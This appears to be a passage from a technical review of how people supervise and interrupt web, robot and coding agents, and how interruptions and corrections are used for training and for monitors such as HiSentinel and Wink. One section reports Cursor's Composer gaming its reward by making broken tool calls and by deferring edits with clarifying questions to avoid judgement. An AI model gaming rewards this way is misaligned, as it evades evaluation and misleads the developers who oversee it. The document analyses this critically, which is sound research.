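Developers can't assume that experience has the same effect in every setting. Experienced people waited longer in the tunnel study, but experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than beginners, probably because beginners approve each action in advance.

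### Four styles of supervising a web agent

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, looked for lasting differences between users of an agent that clicks and types in a web browser. Their dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 runs by 20 people. Each person did the same ten assigned tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten of their own choice. The agent highlighted each action before performing it, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over. The runs contain 2,748 agent actions. The paper also reports 1,476 human actions, but its averages per run imply only about 500.

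The team described each user with four measures:

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\sum_\tau I(\tau)}{\sum_\tau |\tau|} \qquad \text{intensity} = \frac{\sum_\tau |\tau_{\text{human}}|}{\sum_\tau |\tau_{\text{agent}}|}$$

$$\text{position} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_\tau \sum_{t \in H(\tau)} \frac{t}{|\tau|} \qquad \text{handback} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_\tau \sum_{j=1}^{I(\tau)} b_j$$

The sums cover all of one user's runs $\tau$. $I(\tau)$ is the number of separate interventions in a run, and $|\tau|$ is its number of steps. $H(\tau)$ is the set of steps the human took, $N$ is the total number of such steps, and $M$ is the total number of interventions. The indicator $b_j$ is 1 if the agent acts again after intervention $j$ and 0 otherwise.

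Suppose a run has ten steps and the user performs steps 6, 7 and 10. That makes two interventions, so the frequency is 0.2. The intensity is 3/7, or 0.43, and the average position is 0.77. The handback rate is one half, because the agent resumed after step 7 but not after step 10.

Guo and colleagues then used k-means, an algorithm that sorts cases into a chosen number of groups with similar measurements. They set the number at four and named the groups as follows.

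| Style | How much they intervene | When | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | They usually finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | They sometimes hand back control |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | – | The agent completes most runs alone |
| Collaborative | Selectively and briefly | Earlier | They consistently hand back control |

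If these styles are real, the same event means different things in different groups. A late intervention by a Takeover user may only show that they wanted to complete the purchase themselves, while a short one by a Collaborative user is more likely to correct a particular step.

#### Whether the styles are stable habits

Guo and colleagues call the four groups stable, but the data can't establish that. K-means produces four groups whenever it is set to find four, even if people vary smoothly along a scale. Each participant spent only 1 to 1.5 hours on the study, so the measures cover a very short period. Participants could also attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit. Some stepped in early on repeated tasks because an earlier attempt had gone wrong, so they were responding to the agent's record on that task rather than showing a personal style.

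Some of the groups are probably tiny. The Takeover group's data contain 131 steps, 11 of them interventions, while an average participant produced about 157 steps. Unless the team discarded many steps, that group is one or two people. A handback rate calculated from so few interventions could change a lot if one or two decisions had been different. For a user who never intervened, the last two measures are zero divided by zero, so the user's place in the grouping depends partly on what value replaces the undefined result.

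A better test would group people by how they intervene on assigned tasks, then check whether they fall into the same groups on tasks they choose themselves, or when they return a month later. Four participants returned, but they used a modified agent, so their second visit doesn't show whether their habits lasted.

#### Predicting interventions by style

The team also fine-tuned language models to predict, before each agent action, whether the user would intervene. Their headline result is an accuracy gain of 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over the original models, which got only 24% and 18% of steps right. The best fine-tuned model scored 85.3%, the same as predicting "no intervention" every time.

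The fine-tuned model is still more useful than that baseline, which never catches an intervention. The model's reported rates work out to 16 alarms over 251 test steps. Eight of those alarms were correct, and the model missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

Guo and colleagues then trained a separate version of a smaller model for each style except Hands-off, which had no interventions to predict. They scored each version on timing, with a penalty for early false alarms. The Hands-on and Collaborative versions did best on their own groups, but the Hands-on version beat the Takeover version on Takeover users, probably because the Takeover version had so few training examples. These results give some support to modelling styles separately. However, the team divided the data by run, so the same people could appear in both training and testing, and the results are weak evidence of how well the models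 would work for new users.

In a user study, a web agent asked for help only when a model predicted that the user would intervene. The 16 participants, four returning and twelve new, rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 had rated the earlier version. Unlike the earlier version, it didn't require users to check every step, so the higher ratings may come from fewer prompts rather than better timing. Comparing it with a version that asked equally often but at random moments would have separated the two explanations. The study measured satisfaction, and nobody used these interventions to train the agent to do its task better.

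### The same person on different tasks

A person's standard for intervening can change with the task. CowCorpus users performed 21.6% as many actions as the agent on assigned tasks and 16.1% as many on tasks they invented. They may have cared less about exact success on their own tasks, or chosen easier ones. They also sometimes took over because of a captcha or an awkward drop-down menu, which had more to do with the website than with the agent's decisions.

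Some errors are also harder to see than a robot getting stuck. In one of the tunnels, the robot ignored a short new passage and turned into a long one it had already explored. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The robot covered more ground alone in that tunnel than with human help, so both the interventions and the lack of intervention there were poor labels.

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, test more directly whether steps that nobody interrupted are useful to train on. They trained simulated robots on two household tasks, with a person deciding when to step in and a program performing the correction. One method copied only demonstrations and corrections, as HG-DAgger does, and another also copied everything the robot had done without interruption. On the task of opening a fridge and picking up a radio, the first method ended at 90.0% success and the second at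 88.0%. On picking and placing strawberries, the first ended at 92.8% and the second at 10.8%. The two tasks used different kinds of policy, however, so the supervision alone may not explain why the gap was so much larger on the strawberry task.

### Why old and new interventions differ

As users come to trust an agent more, they may allow actions they would once have stopped. They may also pay less attention and miss errors they would still object to. In the table above, growing trust moves a user from A towards C, while fading attention moves them towards B. Both make interventions rarer, but the remaining ones become more reliable with trust and less reliable with inattention.

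The agent also changes. As it improves, false alarms make up a larger share of interruptions, as with the safety drivers' takeovers. If 2% of the agent's turns contain an error and A's habits stay the same, the share of A's interruptions that follow an error falls from 87% to 55%. If A also grows inattentive and catches only 30% of the errors, with the same rate of false alarms, the share falls to 38%.

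This happened quickly with the robots trained by Ai and colleagues. Across eight tasks, the average number of takeovers per run fell by 63% over four rounds of corrections. The robots' success rate without help rose from 25.6% to 93.9%, so most of the drop must reflect better robots rather than more tolerant people. The mix of mistakes that led to takeovers also changed. When the task was to pack books into a basket, people took over much less often while the robot picked up books, but still often while it picked up the basket. Pooling the logs from all rounds would give too much weight to mistakes that the current robot seldom makes.

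Even the ranking of supervisors by how much they intervene can change. Three operators with different amounts of experience each supervised a robot learning to hang mugs, in three rounds of 25 runs. In the first round, they controlled the robot 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. Over all three rounds, the shares were 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%. If the rounds were about equally long, the operators averaged roughly 10%, 13% and 14% in the last two rounds, so the one who had intervened twice as much as the others ended up between them. A threshold for intervening estimated from the first round would have been badly out of date. It's unclear how much of the change came from the operators, since each one's corrections would also have changed the robot they supervised next.

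People can also adjust within a single session. After the first tunnel, one novice in the expertise study thought they should have stepped in sooner, and in the second tunnel they stepped in as soon as the difficulty continued. Tiredness is harder to document, but researchers plan around it. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan limited sessions to 30 minutes, followed by at least three hours of rest.

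The simplest way to protect against changes in the agent is to keep collecting interventions on its current version. Ai and colleagues compared four rounds of 25 runs, with retraining after each round, against 100 runs that all used the original robot. Collecting in rounds gave 92.8% success instead of 89.2% on the strawberry task and 90.0% instead of 80.0% on the fridge task. The fridge gap is larger but less certain, because the single batch's results varied widely between tests.

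### Allowing for each person's threshold

A developer could estimate $h$ and $f$ for each user and replace the labels "bad" and "good" with the probabilities from the formulas above. An interruption by A would then count as 87% likely to follow an error, and one by B as 22%. To make these estimates, someone must independently check a sample of each user's turns. Checking 30 interruptions from each user would easily separate A from B, since about 26 of A's and 6 or 7 of B's would follow an error. Uninterrupted turns require a much larger sample, around 400 per user, to reliably distinguish an error rate of 4.3% from one of 9.1%.

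Korkmaz and Bıyık's model of when people step in includes a term $c$ for the effort that an intervention has to justify. They set $c$ by hand and varied it between tasks but didn't fit it to individuals. Fitting it to each person would be a natural extension, but a high value could be misleading. A user who rarely steps in may find it laborious, may trust the agent, or may be in another room, and without other evidence the fitted $c$ would be high in all three cases.

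Another approach cancels the threshold instead of estimating it. Suppose a turn $x$ has a badness $q(x)$, user $u$ has a threshold $c_u$, and the probability of an interruption is $\sigma(q(x) - c_u)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Take two turns by the same user, $x$ and $y$, of which they interrupted exactly one. The probability that it was $x$ is

$$\frac{e^{q(x)-c_u}}{e^{q(x)-c_u} + e^{q(y)-c_u}} = \sigma\big(q(x)-q(y)\big)$$

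Because the threshold cancels, a procedure that learns $q$ only from comparisons within each user doesn't need to know how patient each user is. It should compare turns from around the same time, because a threshold that drifts no longer cancels. Comparisons can't help with someone like B, whose interruptions have little to do with errors, and the procedure learns nothing from a user who never intervenes. Zhu and colleagues' ratings of how late each takeover came serve the same purpose but allow comparisons between supervisors with different tolerances.

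Showing the same run to several people helps when each of them is poor at telling errors from correct steps. An interruption by A multiplies the odds of an error by $h/f = 60$, while one by B multiplies them by only 2.5. If B-type users react independently, five interruptions at the same step multiply the odds by 98, more than a single interruption by A does. But each B-type user catches only 15% of errors, so five would seldom all interrupt, and one would need to show each run to dozens of people and compare how many stopped it. Adding people also doesn't help when they all overlook the same thing, as most participants did in the tunnel with the unexplored passage.

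The case for trained supervisors is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. In the tunnel study, people with more expertise gave more helpful corrections, although only five of them were experienced operators. The study does not show that training a given person makes their timing more consistent. Some of the benefit might come simply from familiarity. Korkmaz and Bıyık first showed each participant three runs of the robot's initial policy so that they would know what it could do.

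The effect of inconsistent intervention depends on the training method. HG-DAgger imitates the corrections and ignores when people do or don't intervene, so differences in how long they wait mainly change which situations the data cover. RLIF penalizes every intervention, and EIL labels most uninterrupted steps as good enough, so an inconsistent threshold for intervening directly introduces errors into their labels.

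### Letting the machine choose when to ask

In robot-gated methods, the robot hands over control according to a rule that is the same for everyone, so the timing doesn't depend on the person's own threshold for intervening. The person doesn't have to watch between handovers.

#### ThriftyDAgger

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that deciding when a robot needs help can be unreliable as well as tiring for people. Their robot asks for help in two kinds of state. A state is novel if several copies of the policy disagree about what to do, as in HG-DAgger's measure of doubt. It is risky if the robot is unlikely to finish the task from there. With $\hat Q_G$ for the estimated chance of reaching the goal, discounted for delay,

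$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q_G(s,a)$$

The second test catches familiar but delicate moments, such as fitting a ring over a peg, where the copies may all agree and still fail. The method works as follows:

1. The user sets a budget $\alpha$, the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help.
2. The robot sets each threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the states it has visited lies above it.
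3. It hands over control when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.
4. It takes back control when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below the median.
5. After each run, it retrains on the person's actions and updates its estimate of risk.

On a simulated ring-and-peg task with a budget of 1%, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 trials and HG-DAgger in 57. Without either the novelty test or the risk test, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 49. The person performed an average of 43.6 actions per successful training run under ThriftyDAgger and 20.3 under HG-DAgger, so some of the improvement may come from more human data rather than better-timed requests. On a real cable-routing robot, where the amounts of human control were similar, ThriftyDAgger scored 12 out of 15 and HG-DAgger 10, which is too close to show a difference.

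The advantage is clearer when one person supervises several robots. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks under ThriftyDAgger, compared with 5.1 under HG-DAgger, even though participants also played a card-matching game between requests under ThriftyDAgger and only had to watch the robots under HG-DAgger.

#### A gate that adapts to the agent

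Disagreement between copies of a policy doesn't always indicate danger. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from a simulated car. A gate designed to ask for help when the copies disagreed didn't ask when the vehicle ahead suddenly turned right. Later it asked on a bend the car could already handle.

Their method, AIM, learns a score $Q^I$ that should be high where a supervisor would step in. A person first supervises one or two whole runs. Training then pushes the score towards −1 for the person's own action $a_h$, and towards +1 for the agent's action $a_r$ if the two differ by more than a margin $\epsilon$:

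$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q^I(s,a_h)+1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\|a_r-a_h\|^2 > \epsilon\}\,(Q^I(s,a_r)-1)^2\big]$$

A second loss passes high scores back to earlier steps, so the agent can ask for help before it reaches trouble. It asks when its score is above the 95th percentile for the states it has visited. As the agent learns to act like the person, fewer of its actions score +1 and it asks less often.

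With 2,000 steps of expert attention in the driving task, AIM succeeded on 82% of test drives, ThriftyDAgger on 58% and HG-DAgger on 61%. For HG-DAgger, the 2,000 steps include every step the expert watched, so it trained on only about 900 expert actions, compared with 1,900 for AIM. This is a fair comparison of how well each method uses the expert's attention, but not of how well it times interventions. More importantly, the expert was a program that stepped in according to a fixed rule. Cai and colleagues tested no human supervisors, so their results don't show whether a gate can learn from two runs by someone like B.

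#### Judging requests afterwards

Xue and colleagues do start from unreliable supervisors. They list tiredness, carelessness and network delays as reasons why people step in at the wrong time, and they found that a gate trained to imitate human timing kept asking for help when danger was near but the car was driving correctly. Their system, AGSA (agent-gated shared autonomy), relies on judgements that people can make without time pressure:

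1. The gate estimates whether handing over control or continuing is better in the long run, and asks for help if handing over looks better.
2. The person says whether the request was justified.
3. The person controls the agent for a few steps, four in the main experiments.
4. They say whether this correction went better than their previous one.
5. The gate learns from both answers, while the agent gets the same penalty as in RLIF, applied to the step before each request.

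The agent never copies the person's actions, so clumsy corrections do less harm. Step 4 also compares each person only with themselves, so it doesn't matter whether they are generally harsh or lenient.

In a driving simulator experiment, the participants were students who knew little or nothing about the simulator, and the researchers added random control delays to make their supervision worse. AGSA succeeded on 40% of test drives, compared with 19% for RLIF, where supervisors chose when to step in. AGSA required 7,900 steps of human involvement to RLIF's 20,000, and participants found it less stressful. However, AGSA averaged more safety violations per test drive (5.8 against 3.9), perhaps because it usually drove further before failing.

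In simulations, replacing only AGSA's gate with one that imitated a supervisor's timing reduced the score from 117.6 to 6.2 on one walking task, but only from 94.1 to 90.3 on another. AGSA's learned gate can therefore matter a great deal, though the supervisors in these simulations were programs. AGSA still needs people to judge fairly whether a request was justified, and Xue and colleagues assume that they do.

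### Errors the machine does not suspect

When the agent decides when to ask for help, the timing of a request reflects the agent's uncertainty rather than human judgement, and the person contributes only the answer. If the agent is wrong but confident, it doesn't ask, so the log contains no label for that error.

A gate based on novelty or risk could easily have let the coding agent edit the live server's configuration, because editing a file is a familiar action and there was no sign of failure. The user did catch the edit, but late, interrupting at step 31.

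The gap can also persist through training. Under AGSA, people say whether a request was justified only after the gate makes one. This feedback can directly teach the gate to stop asking unnecessarily, but when the gate misses an error, nobody tells it that it should have asked. AIM extends its scores to states where nobody intervened, which may cover some of these errors, but it has to generalise from situations in which a person did act. Human supervisors miss errors too, but different people are likely to miss somewhat different ones, while every copy of an agent is prone to miss the same ones.

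Random checks can reveal some of the errors that a gate misses. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 turns, and its gate flags 700 of them along with 90 good turns. The other 9,210 turns contain 300 errors. If a person checks a random one in 50 of these turns, they examine about 184 and find about six errors, each representing roughly 50 errors among the unflagged turns. The sample would miss most rare kinds of error, since a kind that occurs ten times among the unflagged turns has only an 18% chance of appearing in it. Letting people also interrupt unprompted would catch some of the rest, but those interruptions would again depend on who was watching and how patient they were.

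## Training software agents on user interruptions and corrections

The coding agent's error began at step 12, when it edited the live server's configuration, but the user didn't stop it until step 31, typing that it had changed the wrong file. A developer can use this interruption for training in at least five ways. They can lower the score of the agent's latest steps, train it to prefer the corrected continuation, use the user's words to work out which actions to make less likely, store the correction as a rule for later tasks, or train a separate program to catch such mistakes. Each method rests on a different assumption about where the error began.

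### Scoring what came just before

The simplest assumption is that the user is reacting to the agent's last action. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains personal assistants partly on this assumption. After each action, a separate language model rates what happened next, such as a user's reply or a tool's output, as evidence for the action (+1), against it (−1) or neither (0). It does this several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward.

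In the configuration run, the edit at step 12 produced no error message, so it would probably score 0 or +1, while the harmless debugging at step 30 would score −1. As with RLIF, training can attribute the problem to the edit only if there are many similar runs to compare.

#### Cursor's Composer

The company Cursor makes a code editor and a coding model called Composer, and it trains on its users' responses at large scale. It had already used data on accepted and rejected suggestions to improve Tab, its model for predicting a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same approach for an agent:

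1. Release the current version and collect billions of tokens of interactions with it.
2. Turn the users' responses into rewards and update the model's weights.
3. Run the new version through a set of tests to look for serious regressions.
4. Release it if it passes, and start again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the data come from the version being trained. Even so, Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say that progress requires large batches.

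In a randomised comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. The documented reward uses user responses and depends partly on the edits the model makes. Rewards for lasting edits and penalties for dissatisfied messages are only inferred. If the inference is correct, the first two gains are on the same measures the model trained on. Jackson and colleagues don't explain whether an interruption counts as a bad response or how they divide blame among the steps of a run. They also report no measure of whether the code was correct.

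Composer learned to game the reward in two ways. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The editing rate would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

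In both cases the model avoided being judged without doing better work, just as the simulated lander avoided stops by never landing. The questions are harder to deal with than the broken calls because some are worth asking, for example when the user hasn't made clear which server they mean. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real than in a simulated test, though this holds only for cheating that users notice.

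They also expect agents to work for hours between messages, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a finished result. It would also be harder to find where an error began, because each judgment may be more accurate but would cover many more steps.

### Preferring the corrected continuation

After the interruption at step 31, the agent edits the test server's settings and the user is satisfied. A developer can train the agent to prefer this continuation to the debugging step it would otherwise have taken next. Both start from the same state, so the developer doesn't need to know when the error began. This teaches the agent to recover from the bad edit, but not to avoid it. To teach the agent to avoid it, the comparison has to start just before step 12.

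*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that displays a coding agent's run as a map of its steps. The user can go back to an earlier step, type a correction there and let the agent continue on a new branch. The researchers first interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who found the existing ways of correcting an agent too coarse because carrying on could spread an error and restarting threw away good work.

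If the user branched off just before step 12, the two branches would share eleven good steps and then separate at the mistake, making them a clean pair for preference training. The branching point is still only a clue to where the mistake began, since a cautious user might go back further than necessary. Yan and colleagues' system condenses runs and corrections into written "skills" that the agent can use later, rather than training the model on such pairs. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, the skills raised the pass rate from 65.0% to 68.0% and cut costs by 15.5%. The skills draw on the agent's own runs as well as on corrections, so these results don't measure the value of the corrections alone.

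Agents should also be trained on the corrected continuation when the user has changed their mind, because the run contains no earlier error and the agent needs to learn what to do after the user's message. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents with users who added to a request, revised it or withdrew part of it. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) proposes training on simulated interruptions as a next step.

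#### Training on what the user leaves behind

Another way to avoid the question of onset is to train only on the final result. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, do this for code completion at Tencent Cloud, where a model suggests the next piece of code while a developer types. Their system records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the developer moves elsewhere, and takes whatever now fills the gap as the right answer, $C_N$. A larger language model trims it to the length of a useful suggestion, and filters remove faulty code and passwords. The model then learns to produce it directly:

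$$L = -\log P_\theta(C_N \mid \text{code before}, \text{code after})$$

Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Users outside the company accepted 25.01% of the old model's suggestions and 37.55% of the new one's. The team also improved its data processing during those months, and accepted code isn't necessarily correct.

A completion is a single action, so there is no need to search for the step where a mistake began. For a long agent run, the same idea would mean comparing the files at the start with those at the end. In the configuration run, if someone restored the live server's file, the net change would be exactly the edit the user wanted. The training data would then omit the detour and the 19 steps during which the live server had the wrong settings. Dong and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell which of the agent's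 proposals contributed to the final code when work takes days or weeks, and that the final code may be a quick compromise instead of a good solution.

### Learning from the user's next message

A user's words can provide more training signal than a score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that a language model often answers better after reading the user's complaint. Its method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), trains the model to give the improved answer without first seeing the complaint.

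Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the model's reply and $o$ the user's next message. The method works as follows:

1. The model replies and the user responds.
2. The same model reads the conversation again, with $o$ added to the prompt as a future message that should guide the answer.
3. For each token $y_i$ of the original reply, the method compares how likely the model finds it with and without $o$.
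4. Training makes tokens more likely if the message raised their probability and less likely if the message lowered it.

If $p_i$ is the token's probability without the message and $q_i$ its probability with the message, the comparison acts as an advantage for each token:

$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Equivalently, the training loss pulls the ordinary model towards the model that has seen the message:

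$$L = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big]$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before token $i$, and the bar means that the model with the message stays fixed during the update. The method needs no human labels, reward model or second reply. When a user asks for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" get strongly negative values. An unrelated message, such as a request for 27 times 4, has little effect because the values are close to zero.

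#### Results

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real chatbot conversations, with about 50,000 replies that had a follow-up message. The conversations came from a collection filtered for signs of feedback, such as dissatisfaction or requests for changes. The team also trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on the same number of randomly chosen conversations.

| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B, filtered | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B, filtered | Qwen3-8B, random |
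|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General replies (AlpacaEval) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding prompts | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The other two models mostly made small gains. The difference between the last two columns suggests that messages with feedback are more useful for training than ordinary ones. When Qwen3-4B was trained only to copy the recorded replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from copying those replies, some of which were written by older and weaker models.

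SDPO also adapted models quickly to individual preferences. After a model was trained on 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred its replies to the original model's over 85% of the time. But the same language model served as both the user and the judge, so this is weaker evidence than the results from real conversations.

#### What the message reveals about the agent's steps

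These experiments covered replies in conversations, not long agent runs, but the same calculation could be applied to the configuration run. Suppose the agent had a 60% probability of choosing the live server's file at step 12, and would have had a 5% probability if it had already read the user's complaint. The advantage of that choice is $\ln(0.05/0.60)$, about −2.5. The complaint hardly changes the probabilities of the eleven earlier steps, so their advantages are close to zero. The method can therefore find the bad edit without a label for where the error began, as long as the model can infer which action the complaint refers to.

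It would also penalise many of the steps after the edit. An agent told at step 13 that it had changed the wrong file would undo the change instead of looking for a bug, so the debugging would get negative values even though it was reasonable given the information the agent had. Similarly, when a message supplies a fact that the agent couldn't have looked up, training could encourage the agent to guess when it should ask. If the user stops the run without typing anything, there is no message to learn from.

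OpenClaw-RL combines the user's words with the score described above. If a reply contains a useful correction, a language model condenses it into a short hint, and the agent learns from how the hint changes its probabilities. The score covers messages that contain no correction. The total loss for each token is

$$L = w_{\text{score}}\,L_{\text{score}} + w_{\text{hint}}\,L_{\text{hint}}$$

where the two weights set how much each part counts. In simulations, the agent adapted to users' preferences after about 10.3 sessions. The hint still applies to the action just before the user's message, so "you changed the wrong file" would mainly change what the agent learns about step 30.

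### Storing a correction as a rule

A correction can change an agent's later behaviour without changing the model's weights. TellOnce, a system that Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, built for coding agents, turns corrections into written rules and, where possible, into automatic checks:

1. When the user writes a message, a language model looks for a correction that should apply to later tasks.
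2. It works out what the user wants, where this applies and what the exceptions are, and supports its reading with exact quotations.
3. It compares the result with the stored rules, then adds a new one or revises an old one.
4. It writes a check and between three and nine test cases. A separate call to the model labels the cases without seeing the expected answers, and the check goes into use only if all the results agree.
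5. In later tasks, the check runs before an action, after a file changes or before the final reply. It can block the action or request a revision.

The message at step 31 would probably not produce a rule, because an instruction to edit the test server's settings applies only to the current task. If the user added that the agent must never touch live settings during test work, TellOnce could store that as a rule. In a later run, the check could then stop the agent just before a similar edit, where the error would begin. This doesn't require anyone to find step 12 in the old run, but it does require the user to state the general lesson.

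#### Remembering a rule and following it

Zhou and colleagues first tested whether agents follow corrections they have access to. They used 32 long transcripts of one user's work with coding agents to build 19 tasks with 29 checks of that user's preferences, such as deleting temporary files before finishing. The table shows the average share of checks that six models passed.

| What the agent received | Checks passed |
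|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, an existing memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant written rules | 54.0% |
| All the written rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit checks | 70.1% |

Checking whether the agent followed the relevant rules helped, but picking out those rules didn't. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. The exact percentages reflect one person's preferences and may not apply to anyone else.

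In larger experiments, Zhou and colleagues used simulated users to correct agents on one set of tasks, then tested the agents on new tasks without further corrections. On the ClawArena benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna violated a preference on 99.8% of questions without any memory and on 34.7% with TellOnce. Its task score barely changed, from 77.4 to 77.2, so following the user's preferences was nearly independent of solving the task on this benchmark.

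Feedback about the work itself had more effect on task quality. After learning from 60 coding tasks, TellOnce improved the first answers on 49 new ones. Luna's quality score rose by 1.8 points to 38.2, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol's by 1.6 points to 38.6. After further conversation with the simulated user, Luna's final score was 58.2, against a baseline of 57.6, and Sol's was 68.2, against 62.8. The first answers are a cleaner test of what carried over from the earlier tasks, and they improved modestly.

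### Training a separate monitor

A person who waits for a visible failure often steps in too late. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. Half had made their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by around step 12, but the first visible failure came around step 16. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained HiSentinel, a small model that examines each action before the agent carries it out. It allows the action, sends the agent back with advice (a redirect), or pauses the run to ask a person for information or permission.

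#### HiSentinel's hindsight

The training data consist of 6,923 moments from recorded coding runs. GPT-5.5 used what happened after each one to judge whether intervening would have made success more likely. People then reviewed 2,252 proposed interventions and rejected 25.3%, often because the agent was already fixing the problem. Additional examples of pauses came from points where an agent had asked its user a question in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected.

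HiSentinel itself can't see the future, so a larger teacher model that can see it helps with the training. Let $x_t$ be the run up to a proposed action, $f_t$ what happened afterwards and $y_t$ the correct label. Leaving out a temperature setting, the loss for HiSentinel is

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t) + \lambda\, m_t\, \mathrm{KL}\big[p_\phi(\cdot \mid x_t, f_t) \,\|\, \bar p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t)\big]$$

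The first term trains the smaller model to predict the label, and the second pulls its probability of stepping in towards the teacher's. The switch $m_t$ is 1 only when the teacher is right and seeing the future made the teacher more confident in the right answer. Zhao and colleagues note that hindsight can harm training when it contains information the smaller model could never infer.

HiSentinel raised the number of tasks the Qwen3-Coder agent solved from 15 to 22 out of 50 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and from 23 to 33 out of 100 on tasks with important details missing. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less, going from 60% to 66% on the first set and from 58% to 61% on the second.

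The test was small and its results are noisy. The number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18 when the team reused stored calculations to save computing time, a change that should hardly have affected the decisions. Still, eight runs that had failed without HiSentinel succeeded with it, and only one that had succeeded without it failed. The team judged 109 of its 242 interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful.

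HiSentinel is much worse at finding where an error began. On failed runs from a separate benchmark, it identified the exact step of the decisive error in 9.8% of cases and came within one step in about 16%. It can be useful without locating that step, because advice at step 15 could still save the configuration run. However, its training labels depend on good judgments of individual steps, and those judgments came mainly from another language model. These results do not show that the moments when people interrupt are good labels for a monitor.

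#### Wink's nudges

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for software agents on engineers' everyday work at Meta. At regular intervals, a language model checks the agent's run for departures from the user's instructions, endless loops and repeated failures to use a tool correctly. If it finds one, Wink inserts a reminder, hidden from the user, into the agent's conversation. The team developed these three categories from runs that users had marked with a dislike, and gave the language model real complaints as examples. They therefore used human feedback to choose what Wink looks for, but not to train the agent's weights.

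Wink ran on half of the live traffic for 15 days. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session with Wink than without it. The share of failed tool calls was 5.07% with Wink, compared with 5.29% without it, and agents used 5.3% fewer tokens. All three differences were statistically significant.

A language model also rated agents as having recovered from 91% of the problems in runs with a single reminder. That figure is less informative, because some agents would have recovered without help, and the team noticed cases where the reminder arrived after the agent had already recovered. In a separate comparison, the detector found trouble in 15.1% of its checks when Wink sent reminders and in 18.6% when it didn't. This is better evidence that the reminders changed the agents' behaviour, though the detector was also used to measure the effect.

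### Fewer complaints and better work

None of these studies compares training with and without users' interruptions while keeping all other feedback the same. They combine interruptions with other responses, replace them with simulated corrections, or train on labels from a language model.

| Work | What people contributed | Was task success measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Follow-up messages of every kind | Partly, on tests of single replies |
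| Cursor's Composer | Responses to the agent's work | No: lasting edits and dissatisfied messages |
| Dong and colleagues | The code they left behind | No: accepted suggestions |
| Yan and colleagues | Corrections, combined with the agent's own runs | Yes |
| TellOnce | Real corrections in the first test, simulated ones afterwards | Yes |
| HiSentinel | A review of a model's labels, and sessions in which agents asked questions | Yes |
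| Wink | Dislikes and complaints that shaped the detector | No: interventions, failed tool calls and tokens |

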